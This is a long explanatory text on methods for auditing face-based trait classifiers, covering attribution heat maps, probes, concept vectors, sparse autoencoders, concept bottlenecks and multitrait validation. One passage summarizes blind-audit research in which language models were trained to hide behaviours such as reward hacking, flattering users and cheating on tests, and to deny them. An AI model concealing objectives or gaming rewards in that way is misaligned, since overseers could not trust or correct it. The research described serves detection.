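Datta and colleagues connect the high figures for women's hair with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. The generators may have drawn on that stereotype, but these figures can't show it, because the hair region could have received the same share if the generators had changed the colour or curl instead. The figures of 0.487 and 0.485 don't mean that hair looked alike in the two sets either, since a classifier that separates short hair from long would use hair in both. Testing the explanation would require measuring hair length in the images, then changing only the length and checking whether the classifier's score changed.

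The comparison between women and men has another problem, which is that large regions collect more attribution simply because they contain more pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, corrected for this by dividing a region's share of the attribution by its share of the area:

relative relevance = share of attribution / share of area

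A value of 1 means that the region's pixels matter as much as the average pixel. Datta and colleagues describe no such correction. Suppose, using invented figures, that hair covers 45% of the parsed area in the female "gay" images and 25% in the male ones. The relative relevance would be 0.487 / 0.45 = 1.08 for women and 0.272 / 0.25 = 1.09 for men, and the difference between them would almost disappear.

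A low score can mislead too. The mouth gets less than 1% of the attribution, but expression could still matter, because a smile also moves the cheeks, which the software would count as skin. In a sample of OpenAI's images, the "gay" and "straight" versions differed in how open and how wide the mouth was. When Datta and colleagues kept only images with a middling mouth opening, accuracy was 72%, compared with 87–88% for OpenAI's images overall. Some of that drop could come from having fewer images, and the attributions are for a different classifier.

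These results reveal the image generators' stereotypes. They are not evidence about gay people, because the dataset contains only images of artificial faces. Each image is labeled by the word used in the request, and the same face appears under both labels. The stereotypes can differ between generators. Networks separated images from Qwen, an openly available model, by sexual orientation as easily as images from the other generators, but they separated its "criminal" and "innocent" faces with only 54% to 61% accuracy.

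### Does the map depend on the classifier?

Before interpreting a heat map, an auditor should check that it would change if the classifier changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the new maps with the original. The second compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images.

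Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed the test. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps passed, and Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels raised the score and which lowered it.

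An Integrated Gradients map can show an object's outline because the method multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is just the picture when the baseline is black. If the gradients are random, the result is a noisy version of the picture, and a person will still recognise a bird in it. A simple edge detector, which involves no classifier, also produced images that looked like some of the maps. So when a map neatly traces someone's jaw and eyes, the neatness may come from the photograph.

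Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Integrated Gradients responds to random weights if the step that multiplies by the picture is left out. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially designed tasks, such as classifying images of several objects when only one determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation also passed. The failures in 2018 therefore depended partly on the choice of task. Researchers still use the weight test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A failure is informative, but a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong part of the image.

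### Planting a shortcut to see whether anyone finds it

A more demanding test gives a classifier a known shortcut and checks whether the maps reveal it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the answer to the class it was linked to more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal classifiers that changed their answer less than 10% of the time.

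They compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The results for Integrated Gradients on images with the tag were as follows.

| Images | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
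| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as well when the classifier ignored it (second column) as when the classifier used it (first column), so a bright tag was hardly any evidence that the classifier used it. Only the hand X-rays show a clear gap between the two columns. Every method failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

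An auditor who doesn't suspect a problem may also inspect only images without the tag. On those images, the maps of the two kinds of hand X-ray classifier differed (their similarity was 0.35), but a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the maps didn't show what caused the difference.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw heat maps from a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For classifiers with a shortcut, this group's median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. People who saw no explanation gave a median of 4. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that did reject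 it had received a warning and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

These results cover a few methods and three kinds of shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure that can compare different types of explanation, and argues that some methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts after all. That is a reason not to dismiss every method, but the problem of false alarms remains.

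### A proof that attributions can be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends beyond a few badly designed methods. Its main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another very common method. Linearity means that if a score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

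Suppose an auditor wants to know whether small changes to one feature would affect a classifier's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Call sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising a classifier that does respond, and specificity the chance of correctly recognising one that doesn't, taking the worst case each time. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so the auditor has no guarantee of beating it.

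An auditor wants to know how the score changes near the portrait, but the attribution also depends on a distant baseline. Suppose brightness is the only feature, with a value of 0 in the baseline and 0.6 in the portrait. Completeness then requires its attribution to equal F(0.6) − F(0), where F is the classifier's score. If the score is 0 for a black picture and 0.5 for any brightness between 0.4 and 0.8, brightness gets an attribution of 0.5, even though making the portrait slightly lighter or darker has no effect. If the score is instead 0.5 for a black picture, dips as brightness increases, and then climbs steeply, passing 0.5 again at a brightness of 0.6, brightness gets an attribution of 0, even though a slight change has a large effect.

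The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with the baseline at least partly outside the range of small changes. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way farther from it. Neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and attribution works as people expect for linear models.

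This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for ordinary classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the features that affected the score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. However, the image tests covered only single pixels. An auditor may want to know whether a whole tag or collar matters, which is an easier question that these experiments didn't test.

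Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the model again each time, which is similar to editing one feature of a photograph. With ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the limit on how fast the score can change is known.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the core of the proof has been checked by computer. Facial features are often correlated. A smile moves the mouth and cheeks together, so if a heat map ranks one just above the other, an auditor shouldn't put much weight on the order.

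### Shortcuts that heat maps did expose

Heat maps have helped researchers find real shortcuts that accuracy scores did not reveal. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older type of image classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two had similar average precision on horses, 80% and 82%. But the older classifier's heat map was brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had reported these tags for almost a decade. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

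The map was useful here because the tag was in the corner of the picture, away from the horse, so the location of the bright spot was suspicious on its own. A bright jaw on a face map is less suspicious because the feature the designers intended and the likely shortcuts are in the same place. Even in the horse example, the edited pictures, not the map, proved that the classifier used the tag.

The neural network had also learned a shortcut. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it to recognise them. The researchers missed this when they looked through the maps by eye, and found it only when software grouped maps with similar patterns. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. The maps did uncover a shortcut that nobody suspected, though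 this took many maps and an automatic way of comparing them.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied a related method to networks that learn embeddings without labels for any particular task. The method divides the similarity between two embeddings among pairs of image regions, rather than dividing up a score. They used it to show that PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had writing on them. Most trait classifiers are built on an embedding that somebody else trained, and may inherit its faults.

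A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate with both classes weighted equally, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the images of uninfected patients from the more varied of its two sources. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 25 such images, of which it flagged 10. The evidence for ordinary CLIP is firmer. Its heat maps highlighted a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered a classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%.

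Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to expose shortcuts that have no particular location in an image. They divided the score of a system that looks for defects in factory products by level of detail as well as by pixel. Much of the irrelevant part of the score came from the finest detail. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths this detail away, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were better. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcuts in systems of this type. An auditor who suspects that a face classifier uses traces of compression could try the same approach, because an ordinary heat map would probably spread those traces over the whole face.

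### When to make one

A heat map is worth making when a location alone would be informative, such as the border of a photograph, a tag or the shirt collars in the Danish election study. Integrated Gradients takes little computation, at most a few hundred calculations per picture.

1. Write down which regions should not affect the score.
2. Choose pictures that contain the suspected shortcut, and make maps for the class it would favour, as Adebayo and colleagues advised in 2022.
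3. Make the same maps for a copy of the classifier with random weights and, if possible, for one trained without the shortcut. If the region is just as bright in these, ignore it.
4. Divide each region's share of the attribution by its share of the area.
5. Make maps for the whole dataset and let software group them, instead of picking out a few striking ones.
6. Edit or remove the highlighted feature and measure the change in the score.

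The last step determines whether the classifier uses the feature. An auditor shouldn't skip it just because a region of the heat map is dark, since a feature with no attribution can still affect the score. If the claim is about jaw shape and the auditor can already alter the jaw without changing anything else, there is little reason to make a heat map first.

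## Reading a model's internal representations

A heat map links a classifier's score to pixels. Other methods examine the numbers that a network computes between the pixels and the score, such as the embedding that Kosinski used to predict political orientation. With these methods, an auditor can test for a specific property, such as a smile or a tilted head, wherever it appears in the picture. But people often confuse three findings: that the embedding contains a property, that the classifier uses it, and that it accounts for much of the score.

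### What a perfect probe leaves open

Suppose a network turns each picture of a face into two numbers, a and b. The number a rises with the brightness of the picture, and b is 1 if the person is smiling and 0 if not. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from another model's internal activity. Here a probe can identify every smile using b alone.

Suppose a trait classifier multiplies each of these two numbers by a weight and adds the results. The table shows three possible classifiers for the case where half the people smile, a has a standard deviation of 1, and brightness and smiling are unrelated.

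| Classifier's total | Effect of setting b to 0 | Share of the variation due to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | None | 0% |
| 2a + 0.1b | Lowers smiling people's totals by 0.1 | 0.06% |
| 2a + 4b | Lowers smiling people's totals by 4 | 50% |

The probe is right every time in all three cases because it uses the embedding and not the classifier's weights. Tom White's tests of VGG-Face, which found expression and pose in its embedding, likewise don't show whether a classifier uses those traits. Changing b shows whether the classifier uses smiles, but only the last column shows whether they matter much.

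### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe, an auditor runs examples labelled for a property through the network and records the activity at one layer. The auditor then fits a simple model that predicts the property from that activity, and tests it on new examples. A probe that is too flexible may learn the task by itself instead of reading something the network had already computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied ELMo, a language network that gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from those numbers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang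 define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether a probe has used irrelevant features.

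A control that uses random labels can mislead, because the representation may contain the information needed to predict them. If each person is given a random label, even a simple probe of a face-recognition embedding should be able to predict it from other pictures of the same person, since the embedding is designed to identify people. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar problem in language. Its own probing method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A simpler precaution with faces is to put all of a person's pictures in either the training data or the test data, so that memorising individuals can't help the probe.

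A control can also target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe might have detected only how early a state was. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. An auditor of a face probe could similarly shuffle labels among pictures from the same website. A probe that had learned only to recognise the website would do no better than its control.

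### Testing a concept against the score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that connects a concept to the classifier's output.

1. Collect pictures that show a concept, such as smiling, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate their activity at one layer. The direction that best separates them is the concept activation vector, v.
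3. For each picture in the class of interest, calculate how fast the class's score h would change if the activity moved slightly along v. This sensitivity is S = ∇h · v.
4. Report the share of pictures for which S is above zero.
5. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times. Discard the concept if the share doesn't differ consistently from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could check its results. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, which were more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on them. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, however reliable the captions were, but relied on the captions to varying degrees for cucumbers. The TCAV results closely matched this pattern. When 50 people looked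 at heat maps from two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

For many trait classifiers, however, the share in step 4 is nearly useless. Kosinski's classifier is a regression on an embedding, so the gradient of its total is the same list of weights, w, for every picture. S is then w · v for every picture too, and the share can only be 0% or 100%. For the classifier 2a + 0.1b, the share for smiling would be 100%, although smiling accounts for almost none of the classifier's variation. An auditor of such a classifier should report w · v and how much people vary in that direction. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that even for other networks, counting only whether S is positive can make the result vary greatly.

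The concept vector may also capture more than the concept. Suppose the smiling pictures are brighter than the random ones, so that v is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For the classifier 2a, which ignores smiles, S is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and TCAV would wrongly indicate that smiling matters. This could easily happen in practice. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. To isolate smiling, an auditor needs smiling and unsmiling pictures of the same people in the same light.

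### Removing a direction

Once an auditor has a direction for a property, it is possible to delete it from the embedding and see what happens to the output. If v has length 1, the edited embedding is

x′ = x − (x · v)v

This leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of deletion to BERT, another language network. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before any deletion, it was right about 94% of the time.

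| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Word accuracy without it | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion. The figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word, but the contrast between the two properties was similar when the researchers hid the word. The figures also cover only deletions at the end of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

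The last column of the table is an essential control, because deleting anything from an embedding can lower accuracy. After deleting a property, Elazar and colleagues gave it back as an explicit label and retrained the final layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop; otherwise, the deletion must have removed something else as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that the original deletion method often failed the random control. Using it to remove the grammatical relations between words lowered accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing the same number of random directions, 779, lowered it to 5%. A newer method deletes only one direction for each of the 41 kinds of relation. It lowered accuracy to 79%, while deleting 41 random directions left accuracy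 at 94%. Restoring the labels then raised accuracy from 79% to 97%. Only the newer result is evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

This test takes almost no computing when the classifier is a regression on an embedding, because deleting v lowers each person's total by (x · v)(w · v). The auditor must keep the original weights, because a refitted classifier may switch to other features, as a classifier retrained on masked pictures may.

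An auditor can also add a multiple of v to the embedding, which researchers call steering. If the score rises, the classifier responds to that direction. But a large addition may produce an embedding that no real face would have, so the auditor should stay within the range found in actual pictures.

### Sparse autoencoders and the names people give features

All of these methods require someone to name a property first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find properties that nobody has suggested. They start from the idea that a network can store more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, often tens of thousands, and describes any activity x as a sum of a few of them:

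x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the total size of the z's. The penalty makes most of the z's zero for any one input. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs where a given z is highest and names that feature.

Training a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee that the names given to its features are right. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that a feature a language model had named "names of researchers and scientific authors" actually picked out Italian places and things, with an AUC of 0.989. Another feature, which seemed to represent living rooms, detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it responded mainly to the English words. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)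 sensibly treats such names as hypotheses and tests them by changing the feature, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the advice.

In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activity, on 113 yes/no tasks. The sparse autoencoder probes outperformed the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also did no better overall when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

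The features did expose a shortcut. One feature separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period. This is useful for an auditor to know, but the researchers could also have learned it by checking which words produced the highest scores from an ordinary logistic regression.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values, testing both on language-model activity.

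| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features seem | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these tests are poor evidence that sparse autoencoders find real features. The result doesn't prove that they find none, because the partly random versions still learned something, since training could adjust their other parts. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in it. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. These designs would probably miss a rare cue in photographs, such as a watermark from one studio.

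Researchers don't yet agree on how to tell whether a feature has a single meaning. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) applied two measures to image features. The first, based on a language model's descriptions of the image regions that activated each feature, rated the features as mixtures of many meanings. The second, which grouped the regions by visual similarity, rated most features as having one meaning. Alshami and colleagues trust their own visual measure because it agrees with earlier studies in which people judged the features. That argument is reasonable, but the evidence that the features have single meanings then still depends on human impressions of selected examples.

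### Blind audits

A more demanding test of these tools is a blind audit, in which someone trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an audit Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams detected a language model's hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work.

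Human audits are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

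The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had the target model continue a varied set of unfinished texts generated by a helper model, raised this to 58.0% without examining the target model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

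The tools that used internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders did best on a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features, but in 15 of 16 with some of the tools that use only text.

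The auditing agent was part of the problem. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder did turn up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to follow them up. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. The success rates may also be too high, because the agent was not penalized for wrong guesses and every model had something to find. An auditor of a real classifier also needs to know how often a method reports a shortcut that isn't there.

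### Models that must predict through named concepts

Designers can try to avoid having to name features afterwards by building a concept bottleneck model. One part predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "smiling" or "wearing glasses". Another part predicts the label from those concepts alone. In principle, anyone can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that the model got wrong.

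A hard bottleneck passes on each concept as yes or no, while a soft one passes on a score such as 0.31. The extra digits can carry other information, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male.

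Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score each remaining image for "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar 67% for soft scores in a digit test.

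The network that produced the scores had never been given the odd/even labels, so its training did not penalize scores that revealed them. The scores revealed them because each score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main dimension along which the images varied, and that dimension alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

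Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's score, ĉ, with its true value, c. In the form that Alshami and colleagues use, with y for the label, the measure is

leakage = [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y), or zero if that is negative

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the digit test c never varies, so I(c; y) is zero and any information about the label in the scores is leakage.

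In a much larger recent example, Alshami and colleagues trained bottleneck models on a collection with 158 kinds of object but only 40 concepts, most of them shared by several kinds.

| What predicts the kind of object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true concept labels | About 12% |
| Hard bottleneck | 9–10% |
| Soft bottleneck | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network, no bottleneck | 77% |

Every model in the table that predicted concepts got 98% or 99% of them right. A designer who checked only concept accuracy and final-answer accuracy would have preferred the soft bottleneck, even though most of its success came from information that the concepts' names don't describe. Hard bottlenecks can work well when the concepts are sufficient. On bird photographs with detailed labels, they scored 72% to 73%, about the same as an ordinary network.

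Low leakage isn't enough to make the concepts a good explanation. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a leakage score of only 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that other designs also let information bypass the bottleneck, and that closing this route can make them much less accurate.

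Kosinski's regression on named cues resembles a bottleneck whose concepts came from separate software. It reached an AUC of 59%, compared with 73% for the full embedding. If a soft bottleneck with the same concepts reached 73%, leakage would be the most likely explanation, and a designer would be wrong to conclude that expression and glasses explain the result.

### What a test on a face classifier would need

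None of these studies examined a classifier that infers personality, politics or sexual orientation from faces. The closest is *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025), which measured how strongly attributes that people can name affect the embeddings of face-recognition networks. The effect of each attribute varied between networks, so a result for VGG-Face may not hold for the network in another study. The paper also did not examine the weights that a trait classifier applies to embeddings.

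The classifiers in this dispute are good candidates for such a test because most are regressions on an embedding, so anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how a direction in the embedding affects the output.

1. Photograph several hundred people twice, changing only the feature of interest, such as a smile. Average the differences between the two embeddings to get v.
2. Check on new people that v separates the two kinds of picture, and that it doesn't also separate bright pictures from dark ones or women from men.
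3. Delete v from the embeddings of the original test pictures, keep the classifier's weights, and recalculate the AUC. Do the same with many random directions.
4. Give the classifier a measured yes/no label for smiling in place of what was deleted, and see whether the AUC recovers.
5. Train copies of the classifier on samples in which one known cue, such as glasses, goes with the label, and some copies without any planted cue. Ask auditors who don't know which is which to find the cues, and count their false alarms as well as their successes.

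If deleting the smile direction lowered the AUC from 73% to 72%, and deleting random directions left it at 73%, the classifier would be using smiles, but they would explain little of its accuracy. If deleting the smile direction changed nothing, the auditor could conclude only that the classifier doesn't rely on the part of smiling which that direction captures, because a network may also store a smile in ways that no single direction can describe.

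## Comparing the score with other measures and with retrained models

Knowing every feature a classifier uses isn't enough to tell what its score measures. For example, a score that rises when someone smiles could reflect extraversion, attractiveness, or how friendly the person wanted to look that day. An auditor can narrow down the possibilities without inspecting the model's internals, by checking which other measures the score agrees with and whether a retrained version gives the same people the same scores.

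### Agreeing with the right things

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements that psychologists still use. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other traits.

The second requirement is needed because every score reflects a method as well as a trait. When children rate their classmates, for example, a rating of honesty probably depends partly on how much the rater likes the person. Campbell and Fiske reprinted results from a 1934 study in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. That might look like a discovery about character, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. (The word-association test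 was also very unreliable, which accounts for some of the difference.)

To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske then make four comparisons.

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
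2. That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlation with a different trait measured by a different method.
3. It should also be higher than either measure's correlation with a different trait measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

A test of social intelligence from the 1930s failed the second comparison. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with different kinds of subtests in an ordinary test of mental alertness. These figures give no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability.

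Campbell and Fiske gave no significance tests for these comparisons. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds them and corrects the correlations for measurement error. The tests matter for a classifier because correlations of 0.20 and 0.35 in a sample of 100 people could easily differ by chance. The correction matters because an unreliable questionnaire can lower the correlation between the questionnaire and the classifier's score, making a good score look bad.

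### A worked matrix

Suppose a company sells software that scores extraversion from a photograph. An auditor recruits 1,000 people and runs their photographs through this software and a program that scores attractiveness. The auditor also asks them to rate their own extraversion and attractiveness. All the figures here are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

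| | Photo: extraversion | Photo: attractiveness | Questionnaire: extraversion | Questionnaire: attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: extraversion | (0.85) | | | |
| Photo: attractiveness | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Questionnaire: extraversion | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.86) | |
| Questionnaire: attractiveness | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

The photo score for extraversion has a correlation of 0.20 with the questionnaire. With 1,000 people, that is well above zero, so the score passes the first comparison, though not by much. It fails the second because its correlation with self-rated attractiveness is higher, at 0.35, and it fails the third by more because its correlation with the other photo score is 0.60. The fourth comparison needs at least three traits to be useful.

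Failing only the third comparison would not be unusual, since Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences probably fail it. Failing the second is more serious, because the photo score and the self-rating of attractiveness share neither a trait nor a method. Given these figures, the company should not call its product a measure of extraversion.

These correlations don't establish that the score measures attractiveness, since youth or a good camera could produce them. The score may also contain some information about extraversion. Its correlation with the questionnaire would be about 0.12 among people who rate their own attractiveness equally, by the formula for partial correlations given earlier.

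The reliability of 0.85 doesn't show that the company's score measures the intended trait. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Scoring two photographs of the same person with the same software involves nearly identical methods.

### The Photo Big 5

In an economics paper, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) scored the faces in the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They report that these scores, which they call the Photo Big 5, predict the rank of a person's business school, pay, promotion and job changes. The figures below come from the March 2025 draft (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), which gives a fuller account.

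Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* notes that none of the graduates took a personality test for the study. The evidence that the scores are related to personality comes from the people who built the algorithm. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) recruited Russian-speaking volunteers online. The volunteers filled in a personality questionnaire and uploaded photos of themselves, following instructions to look straight at the camera with a neutral expression and no makeup. One network turned each face into 128 numbers, and a second learned to predict the questionnaire scores from them. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual scores for 505 men and 740 women whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The squared correlation, in brackets, is the share of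 variation the two scores have in common.

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.360 (13.0%) | 0.335 (11.2%) |
| Neuroticism | 0.210 (4.4%) | 0.284 (8.1%) |
| Agreeableness | 0.214 (4.6%) | 0.238 (5.7%) |
| Extraversion | 0.187 (3.5%) | 0.266 (7.1%) |
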